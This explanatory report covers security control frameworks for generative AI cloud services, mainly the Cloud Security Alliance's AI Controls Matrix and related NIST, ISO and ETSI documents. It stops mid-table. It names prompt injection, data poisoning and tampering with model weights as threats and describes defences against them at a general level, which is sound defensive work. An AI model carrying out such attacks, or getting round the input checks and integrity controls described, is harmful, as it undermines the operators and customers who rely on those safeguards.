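# Security Control Frameworks for Generative AI Cloud Services: Linking Threats to Layers and Lifecycle Stages

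## Cloud AI services, their threats and the idea of a control framework

A security control framework is a catalogue of safeguards that an organisation can adopt and an outsider can check. The fullest one for generative AI cloud services is the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), a free spreadsheet from the Cloud Security Alliance, a US non-profit that writes security guidance for cloud computing. Version 1.1, released in June 2026, has 247 entries in 18 subject areas, or domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Each entry has five sets of labels, which include the threats it addresses, the lifecycle stages it covers and the party that has to act on it. To use those labels, a reader needs to know what a generative AI cloud service consists of, who runs each part and what can go wrong with it.

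### The parts of a cloud AI service

A generative AI service produces text, images or code on request. Most text services use a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned the patterns of language from an enormous body of writing. *Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (Burke, Capotondi and colleagues, 2024) divides an LLM service into its data, its cloud environment, the model, the "orchestrated services" around the model, and the applications people use.

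Suppose a small company sells a contract-review service. A customer's legal department uploads a contract, and the application marks the risky clauses. The company uses a model that another firm developed and hosts, adapts it to legal work, and runs its application in a public cloud.

The work began long before, when the model developer gathered training data and trained a model on it using many processors. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts text well. The result is a foundation model, general enough for many uses. In practice the weights are the model, so anyone who copies them has it. The contract-review company then has the model fine-tuned, which is a smaller round of training on specialised examples, here its customers' old contracts. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and a model can memorise some of its training text, so the fine-tuned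 weights need the same care as the contracts.

The finished model sits behind an inference endpoint, a network address that accepts a request and returns the model's output. Inference means running a trained model. Burke and colleagues list the clouds for training, inference and applications as separate assets, and three different companies may run them.

The model receives other text along with the user's request. The system prompt holds the operator's standing instructions, such as which topics to avoid. In retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the service searches a document store for relevant passages and adds them to the request. The contract-review service might fetch the customer's own standard clauses this way. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so a company can correct a document in the store in minutes, while correcting something the model has learned usually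 takes another round of training.

Orchestrated services pass data between the application and the model. They include caches that reuse earlier answers, gateways that filter incoming or outgoing text, monitoring tools, and agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps with the model's help. Plugins connect the model to other software so that its output can trigger actions, such as saving a marked-up contract to the customer's files or sending it to the other party. The application is the part the user sees, including the login page and upload button. Most of these parts produce logs, which can contain whatever people typed into the service.

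Customers seldom know how many companies a request passes through. In November 2026, users of Notion, a workspace program, learned that its AI features had sent requests to Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other companies, and that attackers had obtained chat transcripts there. *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the theft affected fewer than 1% of Notion workspaces and that most of the transcripts were unattributable. Fireworks had promised by contract to keep no data, but it kept some from the endpoints that Notion used, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*.

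Fireworks has also described an attack that began at one of its own suppliers, a cloud provider that ran some of its development machines. Intruders hit the provider on 23 October and by the next day had reached the machines, where they accessed some customers' credentials, datasets and incomplete model weights. A buyer who examined only Notion's own systems would have learned little about either supplier.

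### Controls, and the case for a shared list

The entries in the AICM are control objectives, or controls for short. Each states what a safeguard must achieve and leaves the method to the organisation. Some are very brief, such as AIS-11, which reads in full "Establish security boundaries for agents" in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). AIS-09 requires an organisation to check the input to its model and change or block whatever matches attack patterns or unwanted behaviour, "as necessary" and in line with its own policies and the law.

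Separate documents give advice on method. Control A&A-02, for example, requires an independent assessment at least once a year. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends that the assessors have expertise in AI, not belong to the teams that build or operate the system, and include adversarial testing where it applies. An auditor checking this control asks for the assessment reports and confirms that they covered the training environment, the data pipelines and the deployment infrastructure.

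Separating a control's aim from its method makes sense because attack techniques change within months, and a catalogue that prescribed particular filters would be out of date before many companies had adopted it. However, this leaves the controls somewhat vague. One company might answer AIS-09 with a short list of banned phrases, another with a trained detector and a team that attacks it every week. Both can cite the words "as necessary", so it takes an auditor to distinguish between them.

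Without a common list, every large customer writes its own security questionnaire, and a provider with several hundred customers answers several hundred versions of the same questions. The Alliance addressed this problem for ordinary cloud computing with the Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM), the older catalogue that the AICM extends. The CCM comes with a standard set of yes-or-no questions that a provider can answer once, and buyers can compare the answers of competing providers. It also gives auditors fixed criteria to test against, which makes their reports comparable.

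Buyers can also apply the list to themselves. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Introductory Guidance to CCM* (2026) describes a company that keeps data about a manufacturing process in a cloud database. The company selects the requirements that its risk assessment calls for, then holds its staff, business partners and cloud providers to them. A common list also helps to settle who is responsible for what. For instance, the cloud provider alone is responsible for securing the data centre, though the customer should still verify that the provider does it. For AI services, the AICM divides responsibilities among five roles, from the cloud provider to the customer.

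A list of controls would not by itself have kept Notion's chats safe. The contract with Fireworks already contained the right promise, but what happened on the endpoints did not match it. A buyer can use a list to decide what to ask, but someone who can inspect the system has to check whether the answers are true.

### Six lifecycle stages

Safeguards for a dataset that someone is still collecting differ from safeguards for a service with paying users. Burke and colleagues therefore divide the life of an LLM service into six stages:

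- Preparation: the organisation collects, cleans, labels and stores data, and lines up computing resources and staff.
- Development: engineers choose a design or an existing foundation model, then train or fine-tune it.
- Evaluation and validation: testers measure how well the model performs, look for bias, and attack it on purpose to find its weak points (red teaming).
- Deployment: engineers package the model, connect it to plugins, retrieval and applications, and put it into service.
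- Delivery: operators run the service from day to day, which includes monitoring, patching, responding to incidents and retraining.
- Service retirement: the owner shuts the service down, archives what it must keep, deletes data and disposes of the model.

The scheme draws on ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard on the life cycle of AI systems, and on reviews from bodies such as the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The boundaries between its stages are loose. Monitoring a model after release appears under both evaluation and delivery. Guardrails, the limits developers place on what a model will accept or produce, appear under development in the outline of the stages but under deployment in the detailed text. A stage is best understood as a kind of work, since several can go on at once. For example, the contract-review company may be fine-tuning next month's model while this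 month's is in delivery.

By the time the contract-review service is retired, a customer's contract may exist in the fine-tuning set, the retrieval store, a cache and the logs, and traces of it may remain in the model's weights. Burke and colleagues recommend archiving a retired model with its training data for audits or later reuse, but also securely deleting personal and sensitive data as privacy law requires. These recommendations conflict when the training data are other people's contracts, so the owner needs a retention policy that resolves the conflict before the service closes.

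### Nine threat categories

For the threats, Burke and colleagues took most from *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks and defences from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They arrived at nine categories:

- Model manipulation: someone feeds the model input designed to mislead it or to evade detection, either directly or through a document that the model will read (direct and indirect prompt injection).
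- Data poisoning: false or skewed examples get into the training data, through malice or by mistake, and the model learns from them.
- Sensitive data disclosure: personal, proprietary or confidential information in the service reaches people who have no right to it.
- Model theft: an outsider gains unauthorised access to the model or builds a replica of it.
- Model failure: the service breaks down or gives wrong answers because of software bugs, hardware faults, operating errors or hallucination, which is fluent but false output.
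- Insecure supply chain: a weakness comes in with a component or service from a third party, such as a compromised software library.
- Insecure apps and plugins: an extension connected to the model opens a way in for attackers or gives them privileges they should not have.
- Denial of service: attackers flood the service with requests until legitimate users cannot reach it.
- Loss of governance or compliance: the organisation runs the service in breach of a law, an industry standard or its own policies.

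The consequences form a separate, shorter list under the three traditional headings of information security: loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Runaway computing bills count as a loss of availability. Burke and colleagues note that misuse and loss of privacy, two further headings in NIST's work, could be added.

The nine categories include attacks such as denial of service, weaknesses such as an insecure supply chain, and results such as sensitive data disclosure, so a single incident can fall under several of them. The events at Fireworks in October 2026 involved disclosure of sensitive data, partial theft of model weights and a weak point in the supply chain, and keeping chats despite a contractual promise also looks like a failure of governance. A control with four threat labels may well address four aspects of one attack.

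Some of the threats are oddly defined or named. Data poisoning covers only training data, so a malicious document in the retrieval store strictly belongs under model manipulation. The heading for model theft adds "distillation" in brackets, a term that normally means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. Copying the weights from a server is a different act and requires different safeguards. The document also uses "prompt injection" in two senses. In the threat list it is an attack, but in the pages on deployment it is a developer's technique for steering the model with added instructions.

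Burke and colleagues also distinguish weaknesses from vulnerabilities. A weakness is a general limitation, such as a model's reliance on statistical patterns, which makes it poor at detecting subtly hostile input. A vulnerability is a specific opening that an attacker can exploit, such as a misconfigured server. Engineers can often fix a vulnerability permanently, but controls for a weakness may only make exploitation harder or limit the damage.

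### From the CCM to the AICM

The Alliance created the CCM in 2010, when, by its own account, risk management covered only traditional computing infrastructure. Version 4 followed in January 2021, as Catteddu and Skoutaris announced in *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix (CCM) V4* (2021).

On 10 June 2024, the Cloud Security Alliance published the *CSA Large Language Model (LLM) Threats Taxonomy* (2024), in which Burke and colleagues laid the groundwork for an AI catalogue by defining the stages and threats. Their working group planned to write cybersecurity control objectives next, covering safety, privacy, transparency, accountability and explainability only where they related to cybersecurity.

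Thirteen months later, on 9 July 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance released version 1.0 of the AICM, *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025), with 243 control objectives in 18 domains. The announcement, *Introducing the CSA AI Controls Matrix* (Catteddu, 2025), describes five classifications for every control, two of which are the taxonomy's six stages and nine threats.

The Cloud Security Alliance then updated its older catalogue. *Cloud Controls Matrix and CAIQ v4.1* (2026), dated 27 January 2026, has 207 controls in 17 domains. Skoutaris (2025) reports in *The CSA Cloud Controls Matrix v4.1* that eleven of these controls are new, including one on removing sensitive data from audit logs. AICM 1.1 followed in June 2026, with guidance documents dated 22 June. It aligned the AI matrix with CCM 4.1 and raised its number of controls to 247.

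Bregkou describes the AICM as a superset of CCM 4.1, so an organisation that already follows the CCM can build on what it has. The AICM adds 40 controls. Thirteen are in Model Security, the one domain that the CCM lacks, and the other 27, about two thirds, are in domains that the two catalogues share. For example, the AICM adds controls on input validation, output validation and agent boundaries to the CCM's eight application security controls.

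Bregkou dates the Model Security domain to version 1.0, and Catteddu named it in the July 2025 announcement. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) mistakenly lists it among the changes in version 1.1. The mistake is easy to make because Bregkou's article also calls Model Security "an entirely new domain", which is true by comparison with the CCM.

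The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Machine Readable Bundle (JSON/YAML/OSCAL)* (2026) has let compliance software read the controls directly since 4 August 2026. In April 2026 the Alliance announced a larger extension, a Catastrophic Risk Annex to the matrix and to STAR for AI, its assurance programme. The annex covers loss of human oversight, uncontrolled system behaviour and other large-scale, irreversible harm. The Alliance scheduled the annex's rollout in four phases, from June 2026 to December 2027.

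## How a control is linked to threats, layers and lifecycle stages

The main sheet of the AICM has 247 rows, one for each control. Resilient Cyber's newsletter review of version 1.0, *Entering the AI Controls Matrix*, describes columns for the control's domain, title, ID, specification (the text of the requirement) and type. Other columns hold the rest of the labels, and every row uses the same five classifications.

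### The five classifications

In the type column, Catteddu distinguishes AI-specific controls, controls for both AI and cloud systems, and controls for only the underlying cloud infrastructure. For example, LOG-06 requires a reliable time source for all relevant systems, which any cloud service needs. MDS-07 requires an organisation to harden its model against attack, so it applies only to systems that include a model.

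The reliable way to count the AI-specific controls in the AICM is to filter the type column and count the rows. The 40 controls that the AICM adds to the CCM are not a substitute for this count, because the type column describes what a control applies to, and an added control may be just as useful for an ordinary cloud service. Even the 13 controls in Model Security are a mixture of "AI-specific and AI related", according to Bregkou.

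Ownership of a control, meaning who has to act on it, alone or jointly, varies widely even within Model Security. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's implementation guidelines, only the model provider hardens the model (MDS-07), because the work requires access to the weights. Orchestrated service providers, application providers and customers must assess the risks of an open model (MDS-12), but the model provider does not have to. All parties must set reliability targets (MDS-11).

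Catteddu links ownership to four service layers: cloud operations (which he calls "GenAI Ops"), the model, orchestrated services and applications. The scheme also includes a role for the AI customer, but no corresponding layer.

The next classification, architectural relevance, covers six stack components: physical, network, compute, storage, application and data. Catteddu also calls these layers, which is confusing, especially since "application" appears in both lists. A service layer is a part of the service that a company supplies, whereas a stack component is a kind of technology. Every service layer contains several kinds. The firm that hosts the contract-review service's model works at the model layer, but it has its own disks, networks and software. A safeguard on its disks therefore belongs to both the model layer and the storage component. The program that answers requests at its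 endpoint is an application component, although the firm is not an application provider.

The remaining two classifications are the taxonomy's six lifecycle stages and nine threats, though Catteddu calls model failure "service failures". A control can be marked with several stages and several threats.

### The 18 domains

A control's ID consists of a domain code and a number. The counts below come from the IDs in Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*, which matches the AICM to other catalogues. They are for version 1.0.3, an update of the first release, and total 243 controls, four fewer than in version 1.1.

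| Code | Domain | Controls | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A&A | Audit and Assurance | 6 | Independent audits and follow-up |
| AIS | Application and Interface Security | 15 | Secure software, input and output checks, agents |
| BCR | Business Continuity Management and Operational Resilience | 11 | Keeping going through an outage |
| CCC | Change Control and Configuration Management | 9 | Approving and tracking changes |
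| CEK | Cryptography, Encryption and Key Management | 21 | Encryption and its keys |
| DCS | Datacenter Security | 15 | Buildings, power and equipment |
| DSP | Data Security and Privacy Lifecycle Management | 24 | Handling data, including training data |
| GRC | Governance, Risk and Compliance | 15 | Policy and risk management |
| HRS | Human Resources | 15 | Screening and training staff |
| IAM | Identity and Access Management | 19 | Accounts and permissions |
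| IPY | Interoperability and Portability | 4 | Moving between providers |
| I&S | Infrastructure Security | 9 | Networks and hosting |
| LOG | Logging and Monitoring | 15 | Records of activity, and alerts |
| MDS | Model Security | 13 | The model itself |
| SEF | Security Incident Management, E-Discovery and Cloud Forensics | 9 | Responding to incidents |
| STA | Supply Chain Management, Transparency and Accountability | 16 | Suppliers and shared duties |
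| TVM | Threat and Vulnerability Management | 13 | Finding and fixing weak points |
| UEM | Universal Endpoint Management | 14 | Laptops, phones and other devices |

Model Security makes up about 5% of the matrix and has fewer controls than encryption. Measured by number of controls, securing an AI service is therefore mostly ordinary security work. AI-specific protections also appear in other domains, so anyone who reads only the Model Security (MDS) rows will miss them. Bregkou's examples include AIS-15 on prompt injection, DSP-24 on the relevance of training data, SEF-04 on testing the response to AI incidents and STA-09 on a list of the service's components. The Cloud Security Alliance's *A Look at the New AI Control Frameworks from NIST and CSA* mentions data lineage (where data came from and what happened to it) and bias monitoring among the subjects covered, but neither has its own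 domain.

Domain codes can differ between the CCM and the AICM, and control numbers can change between versions. The CCM's Infrastructure & Virtualization Security domain, IVS, is I&S in the AICM, with the same scope and controls. In AICM 1.1, LOG-08 covers removing sensitive data from logs, a control that the CCM gained only in version 4.1. AICM 1.0.3 already had a LOG-08, so that ID must have referred to a different control. A contract or audit report that cites a control by its ID should therefore also give the version.

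### One row in full: MDS-08

MDS-08, Model Integrity Checks, requires an organisation to "calculate and compare checksums using cryptographic hashes of model checkpoints" to detect unauthorised changes. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model. A cryptographic hash is a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, the checksum. In practice, changing a single weight produces a different checksum.

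When the contract-review company finishes a round of fine-tuning, an engineer with access to the new model file runs the calculation and records the result. Later, someone repeats the calculation on the file in use. If the results match, the file has not changed since the first calculation. If they differ, someone has altered or replaced it, or a fault has damaged it.

The control requires a check at least once a year, depending on risk, and another after the model changes hands. The Alliance's guidelines recommend that model providers create a new checkpoint, with its checksum and version, after every change to the model. They also recommend keeping these records in an immutable log. The log matters because an intruder who can replace both the model and the recorded checksum will pass the check.

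The marks in the next table are inferred from the control's wording and the surrounding guidance, so they may differ from the spreadsheet's entries.

| Classification | Inferred marks for MDS-08 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type | AI-specific | Only AI systems have model checkpoints |
| Ownership | Model, orchestrated service and application providers | The guidelines give all three the task of comparing checksums |
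| Stack component | Storage and data, perhaps compute | A checkpoint is a stored file, which the service loads into memory |
| Lifecycle stage | Development, evaluation and validation, deployment, delivery | The first checksum follows training, and comparisons continue in testing and production |
| Threat | Insecure supply chain and model failure, perhaps model manipulation | A supplier or intruder may swap the file, or a fault may damage it |

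The lifecycle stages are fairly easy to infer. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from a software security non-profit, recommends recording checksums of the approved weights after training and comparing them before deployment and at each update. Service retirement arguably should be marked too, since an owner may want to check years later that an archived model is intact.

The threats are harder to assign. MDS-08 is best suited to detecting the attack described as *model poisoning* in a threat catalogue from the US certification body HITRUST. A trained model is often just a file on a server, and an attacker can alter or replace it. None of the AICM's nine threats quite matches this. Despite its name, model manipulation is defined in the taxonomy as misleading the model through its input, which leaves the weights unchanged. Data poisoning covers training data, and a checksum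 doesn't help there because a model that learned from bad data still has a stable checksum. Insecure supply chain fits if the model was swapped at a supplier or on the way from one. A working group could reasonably have marked any of these, so two careful groups might have chosen differently.

A checksum is no protection against model theft either, because copying a file does not change it. That blank would be easy to defend.

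Ownership also needs some interpretation. Application providers share the task, but a provider that only sends requests to another firm's endpoint never holds the model file, so it can't run the calculation and can only ask the host for evidence.

### Starting from a threat

The company can also use the matrix in the other direction. Suppose it is worried about hidden instructions in uploaded contracts once the service has paying users. It filters the threat column for model manipulation and the lifecycle column for delivery, then reads the rows that remain. Judging by their wording, these ought to include the following controls:

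- AIS-09 and AIS-10, on checking what goes into the model and what comes out;
- AIS-11, on security boundaries for agents;
- MDS-06, on assessing adversarial threats to each model;
- SEF-03, on incident response plans, for which the guidelines mention prompt injection by name.

Filtering by ownership then separates the controls the company must run itself from those it has to ask its suppliers about. The Cloud Security Alliance publishes a machine-readable edition in JSON, YAML and OSCAL, so a company can write a short script for the whole exercise and rerun it when a new version appears.

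Nine threats and six stages make a grid of 54 cells. The company can count the controls in each cell and look for empty ones. It has to interpret the other cells carefully, because the AICM marks threats and stages in separate columns. A control with three threat marks and four stage marks appears in twelve cells, even if the working group had only two or three of those combinations in mind. If the inferred marks are right, MDS-08 would appear under insecure supply chain at the development stage, but there it protects only finished checkpoints. It does not protect against a compromised software library in the training code, which belongs in the same cell.

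Broad controls also fill more of the grid. For example, SEF-01 requires written policies for managing security incidents, which could count as relevant to all nine threats. A cell may contain only controls like this, which would do little to hinder an attacker.

An empty cell is more informative than a marked one. Some cells are empty for good reason. For example, attackers can hardly flood a service with requests while its owner is still collecting data. Others may be empty because the catalogue lacks a control or the working group missed a mark, so the company should consider those combinations itself. The most useful grid is probably one that includes only the controls the company has already put in place, because it shows the company's own gaps, which are likely to outnumber the catalogue's.

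### What a mark means

A mark means that the Alliance's Security Controls Catalog Working Group and the people who reviewed its drafts judged a control relevant to a threat, a stage or a component. Marks are unweighted and do not include estimates of how likely a threat is or how much the control reduces it.

Ten marks against a threat do not necessarily mean better protection than one. Suppose ten safeguards each stop 1% of attacks, independently of one another. Together they stop 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. A single safeguard that stops 90% is far better, but it gets only one mark. Counting is even less reliable because real safeguards are often not independent. For example, two input filters trained on the same examples will tend to miss the same attacks.

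The marks also don't show what a control does about the threat. AIS-09 can block a hostile input, MDS-06 helps an organisation learn which attacks its model is prone to, and SEF-03 prepares staff for the aftermath, but all three look the same in a column of marks. HITRUST's entry on model poisoning starts from the threat and groups its requirements by function, under headings such as "corrective" and "decision support". This lets a reader see at once whether every safeguard against a threat takes effect only after the damage.

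When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced the matrix, its chief executive, Jim Reavis, said it enables everyone involved in supplying AI to "measurably reduce risk". The matrix may help a particular company reduce risk, but measuring the reduction requires evidence from outside the matrix, such as tests of the service or records of its incidents.

Still, there are good reasons for such a simple scheme. Companies can meet a control such as AIS-09 with safeguards of very different strength, so any weight in the matrix would only average the effects of safeguards that have little in common. The weights would also look like measurements, and buyers would add them up.

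The Alliance leaves the scoring to the people who know the service. In its guidelines for A&A-03, which covers risk-based audit planning, it recommends classifying risks by likelihood and impact, and in those for MDS-06 it recommends scoring vulnerabilities the same way. The contract-review company can add a priority column to the spreadsheet and give a high priority to controls that protect customers' contracts. A maker of public chatbots could use the same marks in the spreadsheet but would assign different priorities.

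A working group can also agree on simple yes-or-no marks for hundreds of controls, which it could not do with percentages, and an outsider can dispute a mark in a sentence. Simple marks therefore seem the right choice for making a first list of things to look at, but they cause problems when people treat the number of marks as a score.

### Finer links to threats

One way to make the marks more precise is to replace broad threats with specific attacks. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a US research centre, has done this for the parent catalogue, the CCM, using ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' techniques. The centre calls the result a "quantifiable demonstration" of how the controls support defence, but only the links can be counted. The mapping connects IAM-16, on authorisation, to both "Indicator Removal" and "Hide Artifacts" with the word "mitigates", and gives the same comment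 for each. The threats are named more exactly, but the reader learns little about why the control works against either technique.

NIST (2026) gives more explanation in *NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems*, a draft outline for a January 2026 workshop. SP 800-53 is NIST's general catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an overlay adjusts it for a particular kind of system, in this case predictive AI, such as programs that forecast machine failures or screen job applicants. NIST plans a separate volume for generative AI, so only the format of this one is relevant to this report.

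Each entry begins with the control's ID and name. It then shows whether the control is in NIST's standard set for moderate-impact systems, which the overlay assumes an organisation already has in place. The next field gives the lifecycle phases, chosen from model training, model deployment, model maintenance and "continuous". The entry then lists its assumptions, any changes to the control and an explanation for AI systems. The final field lists numbered attacks from NIST AI 100-2, the *Adversarial Machine Learning* report that supplied most of the AICM's threats.

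The entry for SC-07(10), Prevent Exfiltration, links the control to lifecycle stages and specific attacks. Exfiltration means getting data out of a system without permission. The control is not in the standard set, and NIST marks it for deployment and maintenance. The explanation concerns information that helps an attacker extract training data or learn about the model, and NIST suggests that the frequency of testing may depend on how sensitive the data are. The last field lists five attack numbers, from NISTAML.03 to NISTAML.034, which a tester can look up and try. The AICM's "sensitive data disclosure" is less specific, and could refer to anything from data exposed in a log to an employee's carelessness.

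The entry also explains why NIST left the training phase unmarked. NIST assumes that exfiltration may do less harm during training and that ordinary IT methods may prevent it. The intrusion into Fireworks' development machines suggests that this assumption is debatable. Readers can dispute it because NIST states it, whereas the AICM's spreadsheet does not explain its blank cells.

This level of detail takes a lot of work. The draft contains 11 worked entries and a list of 48 further candidates, compared with 243 rows in the first release of the AICM. NIST also tailors the controls to particular uses and plans separate overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, agents and developers. The attack numbers come from the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, so someone will have to check every entry when NIST revises that report. Software bugs and breaches of the law, which are among the AICM's nine threats,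 don't fit naturally into a list of attacks. The draft's lifecycle is also coarser than the AICM's, with no phase for evaluation or retirement.

Specific links are also easier to get wrong. The draft's entry on real-time monitoring, SI-04(02), discusses poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract information about the model, but it lists only one attack number, NISTAML.031, from the group that the exfiltration entry uses for attacks on privacy. Either the explanation is too broad or some numbers are missing. NIST asked for comments on this kind of detail, and a reviewer can spot the mismatch by reading a single entry.

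The finer numbering does not measure how effective a control is. NIST calls the last field "Relevant" attack ID, and a control with five attack IDs may do less against any of those attacks than a control with only one ID.

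## Choosing a framework and translating one into another

The contract-review company may hear about the AICM from one customer, an ISO certificate from another and the EU AI Act from its lawyers. These documents serve different purposes, so the company should first decide what it needs a framework for.

| Purpose | Document | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and check specific safeguards | AICM, or Germany's AIC4 with C5 | Control catalogue |
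| Govern AI across an organisation and earn a certificate for it | ISO/IEC 42001 | Management-system standard |
| Decide which AI risks matter and who handles them | NIST AI RMF with AI 600-1 | Risk framework |
| Extend an existing SP 800-53 programme to AI | NIST's overlays, still in preparation | Overlay |
| Show buyers that an AI agent has passed an outside assessment | AIUC-1 | Certification |
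| Sell or use AI lawfully in the EU | EU AI Act | Law |

AIC4 is the framework most similar to the AICM. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) wrote it for AI cloud services, and providers use it with C5, BSI's catalogue for cloud services in general. The AICM puts AI controls and general cloud controls in one spreadsheet.

ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, reviews and records through which it governs its work with AI. The standard's control objectives are high-level, as Bregkou notes, so a certificate is weak evidence about any particular filter or server.

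NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) groups the work under four headings: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes it as voluntary and outcome-oriented, which leaves each organisation to choose its own controls and evidence. The framework's companion for generative AI, AI 600-1, lists 12 risks, which *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) reproduces. The AICM also covers some of these, such as false output and untraceable third-party components, but its nine threats don't include others, such as hateful content and environmental damage. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a scoring system for AI risks, criticises the AI RMF for lacking a method to quantify them.

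On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, which will succeed the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's new term for AI. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026) reports that the draft keeps its predecessor's core recommendations and should be easier to use.

AIUC-1 is a certification standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. It doesn't cover general IT security, which is left to ISO 27001 (information security management), ISO 27701 (privacy) and SOC 2 (an auditor's report on a service provider's controls). A buyer who sees only an AIUC-1 certificate should also ask for evidence of general IT security.

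The AI Act is mandatory for companies within its scope. Their duties depend largely on what a system is used for, and *CORTEX* points out that the Act sorts uses into risk tiers but does not rank technical vulnerabilities. A tool that reviews commercial contracts is probably not high-risk, but one that screens job applicants would be. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

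The AICM is the best working list of controls for the contract-review company, because the company has to choose filters, permissions and backups whichever certificate it later seeks. ISO 42001 becomes worthwhile once enough customers ask for it. Neither replaces a legal check against the Act.

### Building on SP 800-53

Organisations that already follow SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue, have less reason to start again with the AICM. They have staff and procedures for planning and assessing SP 800-53 controls, which NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives as a reason for issuing overlays. An overlay can add guidance and set values that the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to run a test.

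NIST plans five volumes. NISTIR 8605 will explain the method, and four overlays will cover predictive AI (8605A), generative AI (8605B), AI developers (8605C) and agents (8605D). The contract-review company would want 8605B, and perhaps 8605C because it arranges for a model to be fine-tuned.

By early December 2026, NIST had not published a draft of the generative volume. The only overlay text available was the annotated outline for predictive AI from January. The project was behind schedule: NIST had first aimed for a public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, then used the January outline to move that target to the third quarter, which ended in June 2026. In the outline, NIST also planned to release the remaining drafts during 2026 and 2027 and final versions of all five volumes in 2027, "pending available resources".

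The project has since changed its name. NIST's project web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, dates the change to 20 October 2026 and attributes it to an executive order of 29 September. The order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Older documents keep their titles, so anyone searching for the overlays needs both the old abbreviation, COSAiS, and the new one, COSIS.

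NIST is also revising the list of attacks that the overlays cite. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a new draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* that focuses on agents and includes a separate index of attacks on them. The comment period closes on 18 December.

A small company that has never used SP 800-53 could take longer to put the standard controls in place than to apply an overlay that builds on them. NIST has asked for alternatives and intends to revisit its assumption that organizations already have these controls.

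Kressel and colleagues at MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, wrote *SAFE-AI* because NIST had not yet published guidance on securing AI systems. The framework, which is available now, links SP 800-53 controls to threats from ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of attackers' techniques against AI. It groups these links by four "system elements": the environment (infrastructure, network, compute and storage), the AI platform (software and operating system), the model, and the data used for training and tuning. The guidance for a control can differ between elements. The framework also includes interview questions for assessors and discusses the risk that remains after the controls are in place.

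*SAFE-AI* fits into NIST's older Risk Management Framework, a seven-step process for federal IT systems that is separate from the AI RMF. It changes only the Prepare, Select and Assess steps, so assessment teams can keep most of their routine.

One of its warnings applies to fine-tuning. Software normally moves from less secure development machines to more secure production machines. Kressel and colleagues argue that a model trained on sensitive data on a development machine becomes sensitive itself. The contract-review company would therefore have to protect that machine as carefully as its customers' contracts. The framework covers retrieval less well, because its definition of AI data includes only training and tuning, and a store of documents that the model uses while running doesn't fit well under any of the four elements.

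### Two more baselines

The standards body ETSI also adopted a European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025. It sets out 13 principles in five phases, from secure design to secure end of life. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw anything that conflicted with it.

The standard is much shorter than the AICM and uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, developers shall test every model they release, while both developers and system operators should use independent testers. The standard's main roles are developers, system operators and data custodians. The contract-review company would count as both a developer and a system operator because it adapts a model and runs it. The standard has no separate role for cloud providers and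 only recommends that cloud contracts support compliance.

ETSI also publishes an implementation guide. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), one of the guide's examples is a law firm that combines an openly available model with confidential casework, a case similar to the contract-review service. The same article says that the standard supports the AI Act's cybersecurity provisions, but that a different committee, JTC 21 of the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, is responsible for writing the standards that will underpin the Act. A company should therefore not assume that meeting EN 304 223 satisfies the Act.

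NIST's Cyber AI Profile is less finished. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) released the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. It has three focus areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first covers protecting a service such as contract review. The draft, NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), arranges its guidelines by the outcomes in NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, so it suits organisations that already report against that framework.

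NIST planned a fuller public draft of the Cyber AI Profile for 2026, but none had appeared by early December. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) still referred to the "next draft" in their *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, which NIST posted in August. Workshop participants had raised the Profile's stability over time and the need for consistent AI terms. ETSI has already mapped its standard to the Profile and will presumably have to revise that mapping.

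### What the AICM crosswalk counts

A crosswalk matches the controls of one framework to the requirements of another and records the gaps. AICM 1.1 comes with five, and Bregkou gives these totals:

| Compared with the AICM | The Alliance's rating | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap | Share with no gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4 | Highest | 210 | 34 | 3 | 85% |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | High | 145 | 97 | 5 | 59% |
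| AIUC-1, second quarter of 2026 | High | 70 | 73 | 104 | 28% |
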